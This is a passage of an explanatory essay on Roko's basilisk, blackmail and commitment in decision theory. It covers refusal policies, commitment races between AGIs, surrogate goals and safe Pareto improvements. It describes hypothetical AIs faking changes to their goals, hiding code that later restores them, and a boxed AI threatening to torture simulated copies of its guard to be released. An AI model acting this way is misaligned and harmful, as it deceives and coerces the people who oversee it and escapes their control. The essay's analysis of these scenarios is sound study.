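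*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), an online article about a related puzzle, quotes a simpler argument from Yudkowsky. A rock doesn't respond to threats, and behaving like a rock is easy, so a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock. He argued that agents benefit from being able to respond to good offers, but not to threats. He made an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. This exception is large, because a threatener who insists on punishing people for refusing might well fall under it.

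Some demands lie between trade and blackmail. Suppose two people will receive $10 if they can agree on how to split it, and nothing otherwise. One thinks $5 each is fair, and the other demands $6. Yudkowsky would accept the $6 demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person making it then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by asking for more than a fair share, and the two still reach a deal most of the time.

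By the same reasoning, the mayor wouldn't have to refuse every time. If she gave in with a probability just below 1/21, the gangster would still expect to lose by threatening her. This would slightly reduce her losses from gangsters who threaten her by mistake. But the gangster would have to know the probability very accurately, and she may find it hard to convince him that she gives in so rarely.

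### Ways of binding oneself

People who don't follow a logical decision theory need some other way to make themselves refuse. The simplest is a resolution. The mayor could decide never to pay and tell everyone in town. This is easy to do, but she can change her mind when the gangster shows her the proof, and he may count on that. Governments that promise never to pay ransoms have the same problem.

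The mayor could also make an outside arrangement that penalizes giving in. Schelling's example is a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he says that $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. In the same way, the mayor could arrange to forfeit more than 90 if she ever paid a blackmailer. She would then lose more by giving in than the 100 she would lose by refusing.

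Schelling noticed that the seller might get around this by offering the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third person has a reason to accept, because he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The gangster could make a similar offer to whoever holds the mayor's bet. The mayor can make this harder by betting with so many people that dealing with them all would cost too much.

Staking her reputation is less promising. Schelling pointed out that this works only if both the commitment and the outcome are public. Blackmail victims usually pay in secret, so the mayor could break her word and only the gangster would know.

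Priya, the developer who could make the AI arrive an hour sooner by giving up her weekends, would have trouble with either method. She could bet that she won't work weekends, but she might want to work some of them for reasons unrelated to the threat. To refuse the threat, she only has to avoid working more out of fear, and other people can't easily check why she is working on a Saturday.

A more drastic method is to change what one wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities like a person's, that starts out wanting only to make paperclips. It worries that someone could control it by threatening to destroy paperclips or kill people, so it makes itself enormously dislike giving in to blackmail. It makes this change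 in a way that convinces potential blackmailers, who then leave it alone. The AGI is better off even by the standards of its original goals.

If the mayor could give herself a dislike of paying worth more than 90, that would have the same effect as the bet. The gangster would have no third person to buy off, and the mayor wouldn't want to undo the change. People can't change their wants at will, but some already hate giving in so much that they would rather lose a great deal.

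This method works only if others can see the change, at least in part. Miller and colleagues point out that an AGI would do even better if it could falsely convince others that it had changed. It might also actually change its goals but hide a virus that later restores the old ones. Other agents would suspect this and look for evidence that is hard to fake, and the AGI might have to spend resources searching its own code for tricks left by an earlier version of itself.

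An agent that hates giving in to blackmail must also be able to recognize it. Miller and colleagues describe two players who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. A player who won't settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, while one who asks for $50 seems reasonable. A barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95 is making an ordinary sale. An AGI that defined blackmail too broadly might reject ordinary trades, or refuse to bribe some of its enemies into becoming allies when the bribe would be worth the money.

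### When a refusal policy works

A refusal policy protects people only from a threatener who can predict it, who makes threats only for gain, and who hasn't already committed to carrying out the threat. The AI in Roko's scenario might not meet these conditions.

Take prediction first. If Priya gives in, the AI arrives an hour sooner and saves 6,250 lives. Suppose that punishing her would be as bad as ten deaths, and let q be the probability that she will refuse. An AI that adds up lives expects to gain

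6,250 × (1 − q) − 10 × q

by threatening her. This is positive unless q is above 99.8%, and few people are so predictable. But if the punishment were as bad as a million deaths, even a 1% chance of refusal would make the threat a bad bet for the AI. So a refusal policy works best against threats of extreme torture. It offers much less protection against a mild penalty, which a calculating AI would prefer anyway.

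Refusing protects Priya even less if the AI applies one rule to everyone. Suppose 1,000 developers are in Priya's position and each could make the AI arrive an hour sooner. Two give in and 998 refuse. A rule of punishing everyone who refuses then saves 12,500 lives and does as much harm as 9,980 deaths, so it does more good than harm even though almost everybody refused. The AI would do even better by exempting people whom no threat could have moved, if it could identify them. If it can't, Priya's safety depends on how the other developers respond.

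The condition that the AI threatens only for gain fits Roko's scenario better, because his AI would punish people to save lives. But an AI that thought slackers deserved to suffer might punish Priya whether or not the prospect of punishment had ever influenced anyone. Parfit would have called its announcement that it would punish her a warning rather than a threat, since carrying it out would be worse for her but not for the AI. Priya can refuse to change her behavior in response, but her refusal gives the AI no reason to leave her alone.

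Timing is harder to judge. Tom's obstinacy doesn't help him if Mara's car can no longer stop. Priya seems safer because she can settle her policy before the AI exists. But an AI that follows a logical decision theory would act as if it had committed to a policy from the start, and that policy might be to punish even people who are known to refuse. Priya might reason the same way about her own policy, but living earlier doesn't guarantee that the AI will adapt to her rather than the reverse.

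## The case that a refusal policy can be countered

A blackmailer can also precommit, and he may do so before his target does. Suppose that hypnosis could plant unbreakable suggestions. In one town, every new mayor has a hypnotist make her unable to give in to blackmail, live on camera, on her first day in office. The gangsters leave these mayors alone. Then a candidate with a guilty secret wins an election and plans to see the hypnotist in the morning. That night a gangster sends her a video of his own session, which gives him an unbreakable urge to blackmail the new mayor and to publish her secret if she doesn't pay, whether or not she still can.

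The video rules out the outcomes in which the gangster leaves the mayor alone. She can now lose 10 by paying or 100 by refusing, and visiting the hypnotist would only guarantee that she loses 100. So she cancels her appointment and pays. The gangster has made a counter-commitment, which is a threatener's commitment to carry out the threat even against people he knows will refuse.

If she had gone on election night and he had seen the broadcast, he would have stayed at home, because he would have lost 1 by binding himself and gained nothing. If both had gone at the same hour without knowing about each other, she would have lost 100 and he would have lost 1.

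A mayor who follows a logical decision theory might skip the hypnotist and act as if she had bound herself long ago to ignore every blackmailer, hypnotized or not. But the gangster could act as if he had bound himself even earlier to ignore such refusals, and she could answer in the same way. One way to stop this regress is to ask why he went to the hypnotist. If he went because he expected a mayor who saw the video to pay, he would not have gone if the mayor had been certain to refuse. If he would have gone regardless of what any mayor would do, her refusal does not prevent the threat and leaves her 90 worse off than paying would.

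### Mayors and gangsters as programs

A LessWrong commenter replaced the two people in this puzzle with short computer programs. The gangster's program determines whether he threatens, and the mayor's determines whether he pays. A program can have a fixed output, or it can analyze the other program and base its output on the result.

| The gangster's program | The mayor's program | Result |
|---|---|---|
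| Threatens only if it finds that she would pay | Refuses a gangster who checks first and pays any other | No threat |
| Always threatens | Refuses a gangster who checks first and pays any other | She pays |
| Always threatens | Always refuses | He carries out the threat |
| Runs her program to see whether she would pay | Runs his program to see whether he would back down | Neither program ever finishes |

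The commenter saw no paradox in these results, since each follows from the code. The commenter also argued that the labels are arbitrary, so any proof about programs that refuse would apply equally to programs that threaten, and abstract reasoning therefore can't show that refusers win.

Two very advanced agents would probably be closest to the last row, but they wouldn't simulate each other forever. The commenter guessed, without much confidence, that they would stop and look for a compromise. When only one side can threaten the other, the compromise might be that the stronger agent makes half of its possible threats and the weaker one gives in to all of them. The commenter disliked this result but could not see a logical reason to rule it out.

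### Whether the two commitments are alike

Another commenter had objected that a commitment never to give in to blackmail is different in kind from a commitment to blackmail people who won't give in. The mayor's commitment saves her 10 whenever it succeeds. A gangster who threatens somebody he knows will refuse loses 1 and gets nothing.

This is true of each refuser taken alone, but the gangster may profit from other people who are watching. Suppose every new mayor would bind herself if he did nothing. He then commits himself publicly to threatening all of them, and a share s of the mayors hear about it in time and decide not to bind themselves. His average gain per mayor is

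20 × s − 1 × (1 − s) = 21s − 1,

which is positive if s is above 1/21, or about 5%. He can therefore profit from a policy of punishing refusers even though no refuser ever pays him.

Roko's AI has an even stronger case for a counter-commitment if its penalty is mild. Priya's extra hour was worth 6,250 lives, and a mild punishment was as bad as ten deaths. The counter-commitment would then be worthwhile for the AI if it dissuaded more than one developer in 626 from refusing. With a punishment as bad as a million deaths, it would have to dissuade more than 99.4% of them.

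The mayors can reduce s to zero by committing themselves without looking at what any gangster has done. A gangster then loses 1 per mayor for as long as he keeps up his policy. But gangsters can also commit themselves without looking at what the mayors have done, and when both groups do this, they get the worst outcome every time.

A LessWrong post about two followers of timeless decision theory makes the same point with a dispute over a cookie. Agent A has the cookie, and agent B has written a letter that threatens to destroy the universe unless A hands the cookie over. If A is certain to refuse, A is in effect telling B not to send the letter or the universe will end, which also sounds like a threat. If the theory told every agent to stand firm in such cases, B would send the letter, A would refuse and both would lose everything. The post concludes that the theory can't recommend refusing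 all blackmail.

A reply to the post points out that this argument treats A's choice and B's choice as the output of the same reasoning, which holds only if their positions are exactly symmetrical. They aren't, because A has a cookie and B has a letter. The proof therefore fails, but this doesn't show that refusing works, because without that symmetry the theory gives no clear answer about what either agent should do.

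The mayor's commitment leaves the gangster no worse off than if they had never met, while his leaves her worse off. This difference is a good reason for other people to take her side and for the law to punish him. It also gives agents who want to avoid clashes a natural rule to settle on. But the payoffs give a gangster who cares only about his own gain no reason to respect that rule.

### Committing before knowing

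In 2014 a LessWrong commenter tried to show that living before the AI doesn't protect people like Priya. The AI can commit itself after she does, the commenter argued, as long as it hasn't yet learned what she decided, just as the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses while box B is still closed. If she refused, the AI wastes some resources on punishing her. But other people foresee that it would punish refusal, so they give in. The AI may come out ahead on average, and Priya can predict that it would therefore make the commitment.

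The commenter granted that a person could in theory defend herself by precommitting to refuse, but doubted that most people are capable of it. She would have to decide to refuse before analyzing what the AI would do, and then stick to that decision after the analysis had frightened her. But the commenter thought that an ordinary person who can't or won't think the argument through has in effect already precommitted, because the threat never reaches her.

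Others in the discussion replied that talk of commitment is redundant when two agents only reason about each other, since each has whatever bargaining position it has. They also asked why the AI wouldn't offer rewards instead, which people would be much happier to accept. The commenter expected a mix of rewards and punishments to work best, but gave no evidence.

The argument is weaker where it relies on the AI's ignorance. If Priya publishes her refusal, the AI may well have read it by the time it can commit itself to anything. In that case, only an AI that follows something like updateless decision theory would still punish her.

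### Commitment races

If whoever commits first wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. In a game of Chicken, for example, where two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) described how this could go wrong for agents he called consequentialists, who consider only the consequences of their options and don't care whether someone's earlier malice put them in this position. He called them bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any threat they believe.

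According to *The Commitment Races problem*, which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other's commitments by the time it makes its own, not on which acts earlier in time. This is a problem for Priya. Even though she was born decades before the AI, she puts herself second if she works out what it would commit itself to and only then considers how to respond.

Haste also leads to bad commitments. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anybody who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The two formulas can produce different splits. When the AGIs meet many years later, each may regard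 the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

Kokotajlo argued that even a clever AGI might not see this coming, because each AGI has to weigh the benefits of thinking for longer against the advantage of committing sooner, which pushes both to commit before they know enough. Damaging threats are fairly rare among people today, but he found little comfort in this because an AGI could bind itself by altering its code, prove more easily that it had done so, and be harder to retaliate against. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he pointed out how badly this could have gone if she had been able to bind herself. He was not certain that the problem would be a big one.

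Updateless decision theory doesn't remove the problem, because an agent who picks a policy in advance has to rely on her starting beliefs. If two agents each start out confident that the other will yield, both will choose to stand firm. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post from 2023, discusses AGIs that commit themselves before they have thought of some important possibility. It proposes that an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility should revise her starting beliefs and ask whether her commitment still looks wise. This could free an AGI from a foolish commitment, but it could also weaken a refuser, because a gangster might tell her about a kind of gangster who never backs down and invite her to reconsider.

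A more optimistic post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could easily resist this kind of influence by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. A few days later, the post's author added a note about a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The revised claim is only that if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposed method might keep the overlap from turning into a disaster.

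The overlap may not be small. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, gave an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done, and the demands add up to 120%. The agenda mentions that commitment races may be hard to prevent reliably. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that being able to read each other's code lets AIs verify cooperative commitments, but also makes aggressive ones more credible and therefore more tempting.

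### Refusing a threat that has already arrived

Someone who loses the race has to decide how to respond to an actual threat. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) bases its main objection to functional decision theory (FDT) on such a case. A person has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably, but not infallibly. She is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not build a useful reputation. An FDT agent would refuse and be ruined. Schwarz considers this insane because, even if people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, she already has been.

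The example requires a blackmailer who almost never misjudges a refuser. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million and he blackmails everyone who would pay, refusing is the better policy only if he misjudges fewer than one refuser in a million. Against a less accurate blackmailer, an FDT agent would pay the dollar too. Schwarz's case against refusing is therefore less dramatic than it looks, but it still applies to the one refuser in several million who receives the demand, because she is ruined and gains nothing from the others' escape.

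Defenders of FDT reply that its followers do better on average because they face less blackmail. Schwarz agrees that selfish people would often do better this way, but he thinks this is the wrong test. He would compare how well people choose in a wide range of situations, however they got into them. He also points out that averages depend on the environment. If somebody is set on punishing FDT agents, an engineer would be wise not to build one. A threatener who has made a counter-commitment creates roughly this environment, since he punishes people for the disposition that was supposed to protect them.

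Schwarz thinks FDT can hurt its followers even without a blackmailer. In his example, a man who follows FDT is deciding whether to have children, and knows they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and also followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So he has children and is miserable, although nothing he does now could undo his birth.

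A commenter on the post relayed a defense from LessWrong, which holds that a person who receives a blackmail demand may be only a hypothetical figure in the blackmailer's prediction, and very probably is if she refuses. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Another possible response is that the two theories are not rivals. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that people on LessWrong have been working on a different subject, which it calls "commitment theory". Schwarz could then be right that the woman should pay the dollar, and Yudkowsky could be right that she should have made herself someone who wouldn't. Parfit held much the same view about the man who refused the coconut.

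Schwarz would rather get the benefits of refusal by changing what people want, and suspects that evolution did this by making people proud. But pride has the same weakness as hypnosis, because it deters only a gangster who hasn't already committed himself.

### Making the clash less harmful

If both sides might stand firm, it would help to make the threat less harmful when carried out. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) proposed that an agent could adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives threateners something harmless to target. In his example, a person who fears that someone will threaten to kill her makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Extortionists now threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody dies if she refuses and one of them makes it.

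A surrogate goal can't replace a refusal policy, because she may still give in and lose her money. Baumann wanted the goal to leave threats exactly as attractive to threateners as before. She would receive more threats if it made them more attractive, but if it made them less attractive, threateners would have a reason to punish her for adopting it, targeting her life instead of the sphere. He thought a firm commitment never to give in might provoke punishment for the same reason, though he didn't consider this a decisive argument against such commitments.

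Baumann listed several difficulties with surrogate goals. People can't easily change what they care about, so the idea suits AIs better. Threateners have to believe the new goal is real. If a woman's relatives each adopt a different surrogate goal, an extortionist may go back to threatening her life, since that frightens the whole family at once. In a later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he added that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive the different threats are.

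Language models can at least imitate the required behavior. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses 101 scenarios in which someone threatens an AI agent's owner, for example with $100 of negative advertising. In a matching version, the person threatens to burn the $100 instead. The aim was for the agent to give in to both threats equally often.

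Simply telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training the model on its own responses to ordinary threats worked much better, and so did a three-step method in which a model detected the surrogate threat, a fresh prompt translated it into the ordinary one, and another fresh prompt answered that. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects, changing how models handled burning money in harmless situations by only about 1–5%.

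These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but the experiments used old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which could only give in or refuse. They also didn't test whether a real threatener would believe the goal was real and switch to burning money.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed a more general version of the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have behaved, so nobody has to guess who would have won. In their example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it, and each leaves the decision to a commission of experts. By default, a commission can send the army to claim the desert or use it only to defend the border. If both commissions claim the desert, the countries go to war.

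The countries agree to tell their commissions to send only the country's leader, not the army, to make any claim, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

| What the commissions do | Result with armies | Result the commissions must imagine | Real result without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first country claims it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
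| Only the second country claims it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither claims it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions see the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices, but a clash no longer hurts anybody. If each commission claims the desert with probability 1/4, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, the default arrangement leads to war one time in 16 and gives each country an average payoff of 0.75. The new instructions raise this to 1. Neither country needs to know these probabilities to see that it can't lose by agreeing.

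The agreement has to bind both countries, because otherwise either could send its army against an unarmed neighbor. Much of the later work looks for other ways to reach such agreements. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs first work out what they would have done by default, then switch to something better for both if those choices would have clashed. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that others can check only afterward. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets the parties also promise to pay each other, and finds that safe improvements then exist in many more randomly generated games. The method still requires joint, binding commitments before the game starts.

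One side may reject even an agreement that can't hurt anyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that a party who expects clashes to do little harm will demand more, so its opponents will refuse to take part. Careless rules could also stop an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. For example, if developers forbid it to change its values without human approval, it couldn't adopt one in an emergency when it can't reach anyone.

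Priya can't do much with a surrogate goal, because she would have to persuade an AI that doesn't exist yet that she dreads platinum spheres as much as punishment. She also can't sign an agreement with that AI. Surrogate goals would be more useful to an AI that negotiates for a laboratory or charity and might receive threats from other AIs.

### The developers who give in

Suppose Priya does manage to bind herself to refuse. If the AI applies a single rule to her and 999 other developers, a mild penalty for everyone who refuses is worthwhile for the AI as long as at least two of the 1,000 give in. Priya's refusal therefore affects the rule only if exactly one of the others gives in. If each of them independently has a 1% chance of giving in, about ten will do so. The chance that exactly one does is roughly 1 in 2,300, so she would be risking punishment for a very small chance of protecting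 everybody.

Priya's chances look better if the developers reason alike, because their choices are then not independent. She could treat the others as she would treat a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, and expect many of them to refuse if her own reasoning leads her to refuse. But developers differ in temperament and in how seriously they take the threat, and many have probably never thought about decision theory. A rule that needs only two people out of 1,000 to give in can still succeed even if most of the others reason alike and refuse.

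Developers who give in to the threat work more, so they are more likely to be the ones who finish the AI, and a few frightened developers might be enough to build one that punishes refusers. One participant in the 2014 discussion remarked that refusing blackmail is not sufficient when other people can create the AI anyway.

If Priya wants the others to refuse as well, she could propose that every developer promise not to work harder out of fear, but this would be as hard to enforce as her own bet about weekends. Developers might do better to agree not to build an AI that punishes people for having helped too little. Outsiders could at least inspect a design, but the agreement would have to cover every group with a realistic chance of finishing first.

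## The case that there is no credible threat to resist

Priya needs protection from the AI's threat only if she has good reason to expect punishment. Most people who replied to Roko in 2010 thought nobody had such a reason. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, other LessWrong users promptly rejected his basic points. If those users were right, Priya doesn't need a refusal policy.

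### Punishing people for the past

Once the AI exists, nothing it does to Priya can make it arrive sooner. In a 2014 comment, which the LessWrong wiki reproduces, Yudkowsky called this the "most blatant obstacle" to Roko's scenario, since punishing her would use up resources and gain nothing. A benevolent AI would have a further reason not to punish her, because it would count her suffering as a loss. Even the mild punishment in the earlier examples would be as bad as ten deaths and wouldn't save anyone.

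Human threateners often gain something by punishing people after the fact. A loan shark who breaks one debtor's windows can expect the next debtor to pay on time. But Roko's AI arrives only once, so there are no later developers for it to intimidate.

This reasoning relies on causal decision theory, and Yudkowsky did not base his whole case on it. He pointed out that most arguments for cooperating with one's twin in the prisoner's dilemma also count against the claim that the AI would have no reason to punish. An AI that follows a logical decision theory might punish Priya, as Bob might punish Alice.

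An AI that starts out with causal reasoning would probably not adopt this view. A LessWrong commenter argued that such an AI might rewrite itself to honor deals that it can't be held to causally, because this would help it in later dealings, but it would have no reason to include dealings that began before the rewrite. Priya's weekends would fall before the rewrite. The objection therefore holds for an AI that begins with causal decision theory, however much it later improves itself. It is much weaker for an AI that has followed a logical decision theory from the start, and nobody knows which kind people will build.

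### Why a threatener would rather bluff

Even an AI that could carry out the threat would do better to frighten people and then punish nobody. Suppose Priya gives up her weekends if she expects punishment and keeps them if she doesn't. The table gives the results in lives, which is how the AI would count them.

| | Priya expects punishment and works | Priya expects no punishment and rests |
|---|---|---|
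| The AI really would punish her for resting | 6,250 saved | 10 lost |
| The AI would not punish her | 6,250 saved | 0 |

The AI never does worse by being harmless, and it does better if Priya rests. Yudkowsky compared this with the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would most like to win the other's trust and cooperation, then defect. Similarly, the agent in Newcomb's problem would most like to take both boxes after convincing the predictor that she will leave the $1,000 behind. That predictor is too accurate to fool, but Priya has no such record of predicting superintelligent AIs.

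So a real threat is better for the AI than a bluff only if Priya can tell them apart, at least to some extent. Let a be the probability that she expects punishment if the AI really would punish her, and b the probability that she expects it if the AI is bluffing. A real threat is then better if

6,250 × (a − b) > 10 × (1 − a).

If a is one half, the right-hand side is 5, and a has to exceed b by only 0.0008, so the AI would have a reason to mean its threat even if Priya were very poor at judging whether it was bluffing. But if the punishment is as bad as a million deaths, a has to be above 99.4% even when she never falls for a bluff. The incentive to bluff is therefore a very good reason to disbelieve threats of extreme torture, but a much weaker reason to disbelieve threats of a mild penalty.

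One LessWrong commenter objected to Yudkowsky that torture might be worthwhile for an AI if it made people even slightly more likely to cooperate. The formula partly supports this, at least for mild punishments. But the increase in cooperation has to come from the AI's actual willingness to punish. If Priya would have been just as frightened of a harmless AI, then a equals b, and the AI gains nothing by being willing to carry out the threat she imagines.

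### What a human could know about a future AI

Yudkowsky thought everyone was in this position, writing that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to become a blackmail victim of this kind, even by trying. Unlike Alice, who had Bob's source code and understood all of it, Priya has read a blog post and imagined an AI. What she imagines would be the same whether the real AI turned out to be ruthless, harmless or something she had never thought of.

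Yudkowsky accepted that two AIs with very detailed knowledge of each other could perhaps rule out a bluff, as long as both badly wanted to cooperate. He saw no reason for a person to attempt this, since understanding a blackmailer so well would mainly give it a motive to carry out its threats.

Priya might not be able to tell whether an AI meant its threats even if she had its source code. If she would respond only to an AI that meant them, a bluffing AI would try to look like one. It could make the same arguments and keep its real intentions in a part of its workings that she couldn't interpret. She would have to understand the AI well enough to rule out hidden intentions.

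The reply to these arguments is that weak knowledge can be enough when the stakes are lopsided. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher expected payoff, by the one-boxer's calculation, as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. A LessWrong user who was worried about Roko's argument similarly argued that most of a superintelligent mind has no bearing on whether it would punish people like Priya, and that the part that does may be a short piece of reasoning that a person can follow. The user compared this to guessing that a strong chess program would usually give up a pawn rather than its queen, even though nobody can predict its moves.

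The chess comparison is good, but it helps Priya less than it seems to. People can make that guess because they know the rules of chess and that the program is trying to win. They have no comparable knowledge of how a superintelligent AI would treat threats it had never made. The AI could follow Priya's short piece of reasoning, keep thinking, and drop the idea for a reason she could not have anticipated.

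Still, her expectations may be at least slightly correlated with the AI's conduct. Suppose a is one half and exceeds b by one in a thousand. A mild threat would then be worth making in earnest, but the AI's expected gain would be only about one life per developer. An AI with almost any other reason not to punish people, such as a slight dislike of cruelty, would probably not make the threat.

Developers are the people most likely to predict an AI's behavior accurately. An engineer who has spent years testing an AI may do this much better than a donor can, which would give the AI more reason to threaten her in earnest. But she is also better placed to change its design, and by the time she knows it well, the AI may be so close to completion that a threat could not speed up the work by much.

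Yudkowsky added that he knew of other obstacles but wouldn't describe them, in case somebody found a way around them. This may be sensible, but it means nobody else can judge how strong those obstacles are.

People can be afraid without a credible threat. A LessWrong moderator wrote that about once a month a new user arrives worried about Roko's AI or something similar, and that no amount of explanation seems to satisfy them. It is less clear that the fear makes anyone work harder. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thought nobody had changed their investment in beneficial AI because of it, but had met two people who hoped a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely.

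### Other AIs with other demands

Priya also has to know what the AI wants from her. Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that people should believe in God because they might gain an infinite reward, has a similar, well-known problem, since another god might punish them for choosing the wrong religion. Similarly, one possible AI would punish Priya for resting on Saturdays, while another, which will never exist if the first is built in time, would punish her for working.

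Suppose she gives the first AI a 2% chance of existing and punishing her, gives the second a 1.5% chance, and expects the same punishment from both. Working on Saturdays then lowers her overall risk by half a percentage point, not two. If she thought the second AI was more likely, she would lower her risk by resting instead.

The worried LessWrong user replied that the two possibilities are unlikely to cancel out exactly, because an AI that wants to exist is a simpler and much better-known idea than one that takes revenge on another AI's helpers. The user also thought that competing AIs might find a way to cooperate and leave humans out of the bargain. And while Pascal's critics could invent any number of gods, many people expect somebody to build a superintelligent AI within decades.

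These points are reasonable, although the fame of Roko's story is very weak evidence of which AI people will build. A rival AI would also have a motive to frighten Priya away from Roko's AI. Even a benevolent AI might prefer to penalize people who gave in, because each concession gives others more reason to make threats. Such an AI would face the same objections as Roko's AI, since it couldn't change the past either and would do better to bluff.

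If the fears don't cancel out exactly, but what remains is small and Priya can't tell which choice it favors, she can ignore it and go by the reasons she had before.

### Threats against someone who may be a simulation

Another way to repair the threat is to suppose that the AI already exists. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong posted a short story on LessWrong about a man called Dave, who is guarding an AI in a sealed computer and talks to it through a text terminal. The AI tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each of them for what will feel like a thousand years. Each copy will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and will be tortured only if it refuses to release the AI. The AI then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the computer.

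If there are three million copies and Dave can't tell himself apart from them, he might conclude that his chance of being the original is about one in three million. The philosopher Adam Elga defended this kind of reasoning with the example of Dr. Evil, who learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should think himself just as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and so ought to surrender.

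Many readers of Armstrong's story said they would switch the machine off at once. All their copies would do the same, and an AI that could copy them accurately would predict this before making the threat. This refusal policy has the usual weakness that the AI may have committed itself in advance to ignoring refusals.

Others doubted that the AI would carry out its threat. Reconstructing a person's mind from a few minutes of typing would be very hard. A copy can't open the box, so torturing one that refuses wouldn't help the AI get out. The real Dave can't check whether any copies exist, and once he has left the room, the AI would do better to use its computing power to plan its next attempt. Dave may feel that the danger is still ahead of him, but by the time the AI decides whether to carry out the threat, his refusal is already in the past, as Priya's would be.

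Armstrong proposed a version in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. This rules out a bluff, but it gives Dave the kind of knowledge that Yudkowsky thought no human has about a future AI. One commenter suggested that Dave could respond by promising that if he later built a friendly AI, he would have it create far more copies of him in the same situation and give a party for each one that refused. Dave would then be much more likely to get a party than to be tortured.

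### An argument from being the one who asks

A later version does without the message from the AI. It uses anthropic reasoning, which has nothing to do with the AI company of that name and means drawing conclusions from the fact that one is a particular kind of observer. The post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* begins with someone wondering whether to do everything they can to create an observer who will ask the same question, and who will suffer horribly if the answer is no. It then compares two hypotheses:

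1. The world is as it appears, with about seven billion people, of whom perhaps one in 10,000 ever considers this question.
2. People who answered yes have come to dominate the real world, and have filled the universe with simulated observers who are all considering it.

Anyone considering the question has observed something that had a probability of 0.0001 under the first hypothesis and about 1 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, this multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by 10,000. Someone who is probably in a simulation, and will suffer there for answering no, seems to have a strong selfish reason to answer yes.

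Even with a factor of 10,000 in its favor, the second hypothesis can remain unlikely if it was unlikely enough to begin with. If Priya had given it one chance in a million, she should now give it about 1%, but if she had given it one in a billion, she should now give it only one in 100,000. The figure of one in 10,000 is also only a guess about how many people think about such things.

The post also concedes a more basic problem. The argument equally favors any hypothesis on which most observers have exactly one's own thoughts, which may lead to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. If Priya is wondering what to have for lunch, the argument favors a universe full of simulated people wondering the same thing. She thinks about lunch more often than about punishment, and that universe and one full of people worrying about punishment can't both be probable.

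In the comments on the post, its author also considered a different approach to anthropic probability, which Armstrong had defended. On either hypothesis, exactly one observer has the experiences Priya identifies as her own. Her existence is therefore no more surprising in the ordinary world than in the simulated one, so the factor of 10,000 disappears. The author wasn't sure which approach was right, and philosophers still disagree about how to reason in such cases.

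Even if the probabilities were correct, Priya would have an unusually strong reason to answer no. Answering yes means helping to create people who will suffer horribly if they make the wrong choice. Someone who cares only about herself might accept that to keep herself safe, but Priya works on AI because she wants less suffering, and she would be agreeing to cause a great deal of it to avoid suffering herself. Another participant objected on similar grounds to a proposed defense, which was to threaten the AI in return by committing to create thousands of other AIs and punish any that tortured simulated people. The objection was that this too would mean creating minds in order to punish them.

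### AIs that already exist

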